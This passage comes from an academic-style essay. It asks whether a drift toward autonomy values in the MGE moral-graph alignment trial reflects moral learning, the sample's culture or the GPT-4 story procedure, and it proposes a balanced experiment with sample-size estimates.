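A convert can compare two outlooks from experience, a comparison that national averages don't capture. In 2000, Jensen published two case studies of people who had moved between religious liberalism and conservatism. Case studies are useful here because they can show how a person's reasons change and what the person misses afterwards. But two cases can't establish which direction is more common, and neither can the MGE interview with a woman who moved from self-concern to faith.

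Counts of converts can be misleading because a larger group has more members who could leave. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 people belong to a conservative church and 200 to a liberal one, and that a fifth of each group switches every decade. In the first decade, 160 people move to the liberal church and 40 move to the conservative one. Four people become liberal for every one who becomes conservative, even though members of both churches are equally likely to switch. If the rates never change, the churches end up with 500 members each, and 100 people move in each direction every decade.

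To conclude that people settle on the liberal side, one has to compare the rates at which conservatives and liberals switch. If a fifth of the conservatives but only a twentieth of the liberals switched each decade, the liberal church would eventually have 80% of the members. Even then, the membership figures would not show why people switched. People change churches because they marry or move house, and someone who leaves a church may keep most of its ethics.

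How much people lose by switching also matters. Most of the young Amish in Shweder's example return to their church, and because they know something of both lives, their return seems to be evidence for Community and Divinity. But they may lose their family and friends if they stay outside, while someone who leaves a liberal church usually risks much less. A fair count would compare people from each side who risk similar losses by leaving.

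Converts also experience their two outlooks at different ages. A woman who left a strict church at 15 knew its ethic as a child and knows personal choice as an adult. In Jensen and McKenzie's interviews, evangelicals gave far more divinity reasons in adolescence than in childhood, so she may have left before she learned the adult version of her faith. A man who joins the same church at 30 misses the childhood version, since he has never depended on its elders as a child does. Researchers could allow for this by interviewing only people who had lived by both outlooks as adults, and asking them what each had made easier to see.

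Because of globalization, many people hold two outlooks without having converted from one to the other. In McKenzie's Thai research, some urban adolescents combined divinity reasons with autonomy reasons rather than simply exchanging one ethic for another. Living with both outlooks may have led them to mix the two, which MGE's designers might recognise as balancing.

### Four causes of a trend toward Autonomy

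People who move toward Autonomy may do so because they have come to understand something, or because they have become richer and safer, spent longer at school, or been influenced by powerful countries. These causes can work together, but they imply different things about when a trend should reverse and what should happen in rich religious societies.

| Cause | When values should move back | What to expect in rich religious societies |
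|---|---|---|
| Better understanding | Rarely, among people who know both outlooks | Movement once people can safely try both |
| Wealth and security | After wars and economic crises, until conditions improve | Movement toward Autonomy, perhaps after a generation |
| Schooling | When schools reach fewer people or teach different values | Movement as schooling spreads, unless schools teach obedience |
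| Powerful countries | When other powers gain influence or people turn against the West | Resistance, since wealth makes a society less dependent |

Security is the explanation that best fits the known dips in Welzel's index. He attributes these temporary falls to the upheaval of German reunification, Argentina's financial collapse in the late 1990s and the attacks of September 11, 2001. People don't lose an insight because of a crisis. They may put order first for a while and still think freedom is wiser, but the survey doesn't measure the difference between this and a change of mind.

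Wealth is a weaker general explanation. In several Middle Eastern countries it has not weakened religion, and in some of them, religiosity has risen with income. Those countries may not have been rich long enough for religion to weaken, or their people may value Islam partly as a sign of independence from the West. Richer countries in Europe have more distinctive values, but there is no reliable link between wealth and distinctive values in Asia or Africa.

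The effect of schooling varies too. In Welzel's analysis of 111,834 people in 86 societies, people with more education generally scored higher, but the gap was smaller in Islamic, East Asian and sub-Saharan African societies than in the West. This suggests that what schools teach, or what the surrounding society rewards, matters as well as learning to think for oneself. If education worked only by teaching people to think for themselves, and thinking for oneself led to Autonomy, the gap should be similar everywhere.

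National values have come to resemble those of neighbouring countries more closely, which fits regional influence better than a single Western one. The standardised link between distance and difference in values roughly doubled, from 0.16 in the first round to 0.35 in the seventh. Outside power may change a country's laws much faster than its morality. Welzel points out that Western aid and pressure brought elections to many countries whose people had not adopted the values behind them. He also accepts that governments such as China's and Russia's can weaken the effect of education by promoting national loyalty, though he thinks they can only delay the change in values.

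The learning view offers a good explanation for the flat scores in unfree countries. People can't compare two ways of life if the police, their relatives or their employers punish them for trying one. On this view, scores should rise only where people are free to experiment, which is roughly what the critics' own figures show. But the free countries of 1995 were also mostly richer and closer to the West, so wealth and Western influence could also explain those figures.

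Countries that gained political freedom later offer a better test. Indonesia has held free elections since 1999, yet it scored 0.32 in both its first survey and its latest, 17 years apart. Brazil, a democracy since the 1980s, rose from 0.37 to 0.47. Elections don't guarantee that a daughter can refuse a marriage or a believer can leave a mosque, so Indonesians may still have had little chance to try both lives. But to use that defence, supporters of the learning view need a measure of private freedom that doesn't depend on whether people have moved toward Autonomy.

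## How the procedure could tilt the votes, and an experiment to tell the explanations apart

Surveys and conversions at least involve changes that people have lived through. MGE's voters instead read stories, written by GPT-4, in which someone moved from one value collected in the interviews to another, and judged the change. Four features of this procedure could produce an autonomy drift even among voters who have no preference for the Ethic of Autonomy.

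### Commands become things to notice

MGE has no way to record a bare command. Klingefjord and colleagues define values as "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental". If a participant offers a rule, the interviewing chatbot can ask, "What is the 'good thing' that the rule is there to enable?"

The question works well for a rule against phones at dinner, which exists to protect conversation, but much less well for a divine command. Someone who obeys God because God has the authority to command may have no further good to name. The definition also requires people to regard attending to their criteria as "part of living well". Many devout people see obedience that way, but others think a duty binds them even when it makes their lives worse.

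To defend the translation, the Meaning Alignment Institute reports that people endorsed their cards as a better account of what they cared about than their first replies. Republicans felt even better represented than Democrats, which is some evidence against a simple bias toward liberals. But the institute concedes in a note that "there is not always an underlying value beneath a rule", and that in those cases the chatbot tends to find something else that matters to the person. A participant can sincerely endorse that substitute even though it leaves out the original rule.

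The translation probably pushes toward Autonomy. The rule about following a religious leader lost its religious content when it became a wish for wise mentors. In another of the institute's examples, "Her body, her choice" became an acknowledgement that people have to live with their decisions, and both the slogan and its translation belong to Autonomy.

A larger pool of Autonomy cards would not produce a drift by itself, but translating a command into a card can also make it look empty. The "Religious Adherence" card tells the adviser to attend to actions that align with the user's beliefs. This restates the rule without explaining what is good about it, whereas the curiosity card describes a person's eyes lighting up. Voters may choose a vivid card over a vague one whichever ethic it belongs to, and commands are especially likely to end up on vague cards.

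### Judging other people's lives

The researchers' scoring prompt lists "strong normative judgments about the lives of others" as a sign of ideology. The prompt can't have changed any votes, because the researchers used it only to rate opening messages. But the interview follows a similar idea. It asks about the participant's own choices, which turns a claim about what everyone must do into a description of how one person lives.

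This treatment disadvantages some moral claims more than others. "God forbids this to everyone" openly judges other people. "Nobody has the right to interfere with her decision" is just as universal and condemns anyone who interferes, but it sounds like a refusal to judge. If the chatbot accepts the second claim as a personal value and keeps questioning the first, the interview favours Autonomy. Researchers could check this by running matched pairs of such statements through the scoring prompt.

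Klingefjord and colleagues expected that ideological participants might feel the process was trying to convert them. They found no correlation between the ideology score of a person's first message and how well the person later felt the values represented them, which makes widespread resentment unlikely. But because the score combines slogans from every side, this result doesn't show that the interview preserved both kinds of claim equally well.

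### Every story describes a gain

Klingefjord and colleagues say that their chain of prompts makes the changes "seem like plausible gains in wisdom". The published example includes no prompt asking GPT-4 what the narrator might have lost. A voter who accepts the facts of the astronomy story has little reason to say no.

The opposite story is just as easy to write. For example, a woman might follow every new enthusiasm and drop each one when it gets dull. Then she joins a choir, where the other altos depend on her to learn her part, and finds that if she keeps practicing through the dull weeks, she gets to sing music she loves. She comes to value discipline over curiosity. If voters endorsed both stories, the direction of the arrow in the graph would depend on which one GPT-4 happened to write.

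The researchers compare the stories to deliberative democracy, in which people hear reasons before they vote, and 70.3% of participants said they had learned something about other people's values. But people who deliberate normally hear the opposing case too. Klingefjord and colleagues admit model bias, and the institute warns of a related danger with more advanced systems. It says AI models can extend a moral graph safely only if they cannot produce reasoning that "sounds good" for arbitrary changes. Nobody has shown that GPT-4 met this condition in 2023.

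A persuasive story pushes voters toward whichever value comes second, so it favours Autonomy only if GPT-4 wrote more stories that moved toward Autonomy or wrote those stories better. Voters in the trial rarely disagreed about an edge's direction. This would happen if they held firm views, but also if GPT-4 seldom wrote the reverse story.

### Advice to a stranger

Participants in the abortion scenario read the instruction "Help us figure out how ChatGPT should respond to questions like this one". A woman who would tell her own daughter that God forbids abortion may not want a chatbot to say so to a girl it knows nothing about. In the study *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), some users questioned whether to seek moral or religious guidance from AI because it lacks spiritual authority. Participants who feel this way might leave God out of their answer and tell the chatbot to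 respect the girl's choice.

This would push the cards toward Autonomy, but probably less among evangelicals, who appealed to God more on public issues than on private ones in Jensen and McKenzie's interviews. The scenario also says the girl is a Christian, which invites a religious answer. *FaithfulBench* (Kadous, Olsen and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which AI models answering ethical questions that touch on religion mentioned it less often than a representative sample of American adults expected.

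Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem. They asked people what values they would use in responding, although a language model would apply those values, and they note that the best values for an AI therapist may differ from those for a human one. The stories add another mismatch, because voters judge whether a narrator has grown wiser in his own life, but the winning value then guides advice to other people. A man may become wiser by learning to trust his conscience, yet give poor advice if he tells every stranger to do the same.

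### Whether language models favour autonomy

Recent tests suggest that language models often favour personal choice when they give advice. Kadous and colleagues gave five models 555 dilemmas from seven religious traditions and a secular one, and two AI judges scored the replies against each tradition's texts, from −1 to +1. One judge, Gemini 3.6 Flash, was also one of the five models. When users didn't name their faith and pushed back once, replies averaged −0.03 for Catholicism and Sunni Islam, and +0.45 for Buddhism, Taoism and secular wisdom. Adding one line that named the faith raised the Catholic and Sunni average to +0.40. Kadous and colleagues attribute the failures to a default outlook from secular counselling, whose first principle they summarise as "Autonomy is sovereign". They base this explanation on their own reading of a sample of conversations, not a systematic count.

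*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) put ten personal dilemmas to three models on behalf of users from ten countries. On average, the advice was more individualist than local survey answers by 0.76 points on a five-point scale. It was less individualist than the survey answers for Japanese users and for employees who disagreed with a manager. The size of the gap is doubtful because the rescaled survey averages put China at the very bottom of the scale on authority and Japan at the very top on divorce, which would require every respondent to have given the most extreme answer. The models' high score for promoting autonomy, about 4.6 out of 5, does not depend on the surveys, but a single AI judge assigned it.

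Other results point the other way. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) compares the alternatives that people and six models proposed when advising someone in a dilemma. Freedom made up 6.0% of the values in people's alternatives and a smaller share in those of five models, while five models expressed cooperation more often than people did. In earlier research cited in *Cross-cultural value alignment frameworks for responsible AI governance* (2025), models put community before the individual in 72% of cases, but chose truth over loyalty in 93%. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) likewise reports that models predicted people would give loyalty more weight in closer relationships, but hardly gave it more weight in their own decisions.

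Models may therefore be more inclined to neglect particular loyalties and religious obligations than to put individuals before groups. This research makes a tilt in the trial plausible but doesn't show that there was one, because none of it tested the 2023 version of GPT-4 on stories about changing values.

### Why one American sample settles so little

Suppose that coders count the 2023 graph and find a clear drift toward Autonomy. Suppose also that such a drift had a probability of 0.8 if voters were recognising moral learning, and 0.9 if they were expressing their own culture. Someone who thought the two explanations equally likely should now hold odds of

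0.8 : 0.9

or 8 to 9. The probability of learning falls from 50% to 47%. Someone who began at 80% would end at 78%. If the procedure is a third candidate, also with a probability of 0.9, and all three start level, learning ends at 31% and the other two at 35% each.

A second sample of similar Americans would hardly change these odds. The figure of 0.8 is already generous to the learning explanation, because Autonomy's share of people's reasons often falls as they grow up.

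Evidence is more useful when the explanations predict different results. Suppose religious conservatives also endorsed moves toward Autonomy and rejected the same moves in reverse. If that result had a probability of 0.6 under the learning explanation and 0.15 under the sample-culture explanation, it would raise the odds in favor of learning from even to 4 to 1, and the probability of learning from 50% to 80%.

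### The same cards in both directions

An experiment could produce this kind of evidence by using fixed pairs of cards and varying three things: the direction of the story, the voter's religious outlook, and whose life the question is about. That gives eight versions of the task for each pair.

Twelve pairs would be a reasonable start, six joining Autonomy to Divinity and six joining Autonomy to Community. People who live by each ethic should help write its cards, so that a card about obedience is as full and specific as one about choice. A few pairs could have a second version in which a command keeps its original wording, to measure the effect of the translation.

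Each pair needs two stories of equal length, one in each direction. A language model could write half of the stories, and people who have made such changes could write the other half. Someone who holds the value at the end of a story should confirm that the story presents it well, because a model might write weaker stories about becoming devout. However, Kadous and colleagues found gains after naming the user's faith, which suggests that clear instructions would help.

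Half the voters would be religious liberals and half religious conservatives, with similar schooling in both groups. Researchers would classify them by their views on scripture and God's law. Before reading a story, voters would say what each card protects, so researchers could check whether they understood both. Each voter would see a given pair only once.

Half of the voters would learn that the chosen value will guide an AI's advice to strangers. The other half would imagine facing the decision themselves and say whether the same change would make them wiser. An additional, smaller group could judge what a friend should say, to test whether voters are reluctant to have an AI preach or to have anyone preach.

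### What each explanation predicts

The percentages in this table are invented. They show the share of voters who would say the narrator became wiser if only one explanation applied.

| Voters and story | Learning | Sample culture | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals, toward Autonomy | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Liberals, away from Autonomy | 30% | 30% | 65% |
| Conservatives, toward Autonomy | 70% | 30% | 70% |
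| Conservatives, away from Autonomy | 35% | 75% | 65% |
| Effect of asking about the voter's own life | Little change | The two groups move closer together | Both groups endorse fewer moves toward Autonomy |

A trial with mostly liberal voters and mostly one-way stories would provide data for only the first row, where the three explanations predict almost the same thing. The second row separates the procedure explanation from the other two, because people who recognise a real gain should reject its reverse. The third and fourth rows separate learning from sample culture.

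The last row follows from Jensen and McKenzie's interviews, in which the gap between mainline and evangelical adults nearly disappeared on private issues. If people leave faith out only because they are instructing a machine, both groups should include it when the question is about themselves.

The effect of sample culture should also depend on the type of pair. According to *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation* (2026), earlier research found that religious people, conservatives and people in collectivist cultures give more weight to loyalty, authority and sanctity. A 2023 study of 25 populations, cited in *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), found that populations differed most on those three concerns and supported care and equality more evenly. Voters from different cultures should therefore disagree most over sanctity and authority, and least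 over control pairs about helping someone in pain. In Jensen's 1998 interviews, both religious groups used community reasons about equally often, which suggests a smaller gap on the Community pairs.

### How many votes each pair needs

Suppose the researchers want to detect a 20-point difference between two versions of a task, such as 60% approval against 40%. By the usual standards, they accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The number of votes needed for each version is about

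7.84 × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6) / 0.2² ≈ 94

where 7.84 reflects those two standards. Rounding up to 95 votes for each of the eight versions gives 760 votes per pair. In the 2023 trial, an edge had at most 15 votes on average, which leaves a margin of error of about 25 percentage points either way. With 95 votes the margin is about 10.

Testing whether liberals and conservatives prefer different directions means comparing two gaps, which takes about 190 votes for each combination of group and direction. The researchers would have enough votes if they pooled those about strangers with those about voters' own lives. Detecting whether the gap between the groups differs between these two kinds of votes would take more votes, so they would have to pool several pairs.

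Twelve pairs need 9,120 votes. If each person judged six stories, 1,520 people would be enough, about three times as many as in 2023. They wouldn't need a long interview, because the cards would already exist.

Researchers who care more about the general pattern than about any single pair should spread the votes over more pairs. The same 9,120 votes would cover 38 pairs with 30 votes per version. Each pair's result would be less certain, but the average would depend less on which pairs the researchers had chosen.

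### Results that would remain ambiguous

If voters endorsed both directions, the most obvious explanation would be that the story had swayed them. But both narrators might have become wiser, because each had held a poor version of the old value. The one who leaves faith may have obeyed out of fear, and the one who finds it may have been selfish. Some people also say yes to almost any question. It would help to measure these effects if the experiment showed other voters the two cards without a story and included a few changes that nobody should consider an improvement.

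A split between liberals and conservatives would fit the explanation that the votes reflect the sample's culture, but one direction could still be wiser, since one group may see something the other misses. The voters' earlier answers about what each card protects would help separate these possibilities. If the gap were smaller among people who could explain both values well, differences in understanding would account for part of the disagreement. If it were the same, it would be harder to argue that learning explains the votes.

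The causes could also combine. Conservatives might reject most moves toward Autonomy and still approve of them 15 percentage points more often after a moving story. In that case it would be better to estimate the size of each effect than to choose one explanation.

Agreement between the two American groups would be the easiest result to overrate. The 4-to-1 odds in favour of learning are based on the assumption that sample culture means religious outlook. But religious liberals and conservatives in the United States also share schools, films and laws, and Jensen found a national difference among liberals. If a shared national culture would produce the same agreement with a probability of 0.5, compared with 0.6 for learning, the odds fall to 6 to 5 and the probability of learning is about 55%.

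Running the experiment with religious liberals and conservatives in Bhubaneswar or Lagos would test for this, if local people wrote the stories and checked the translations. Recruiting online could undo much of the benefit, because people there who answer English-language surveys may have more in common with American students than with their neighbours.
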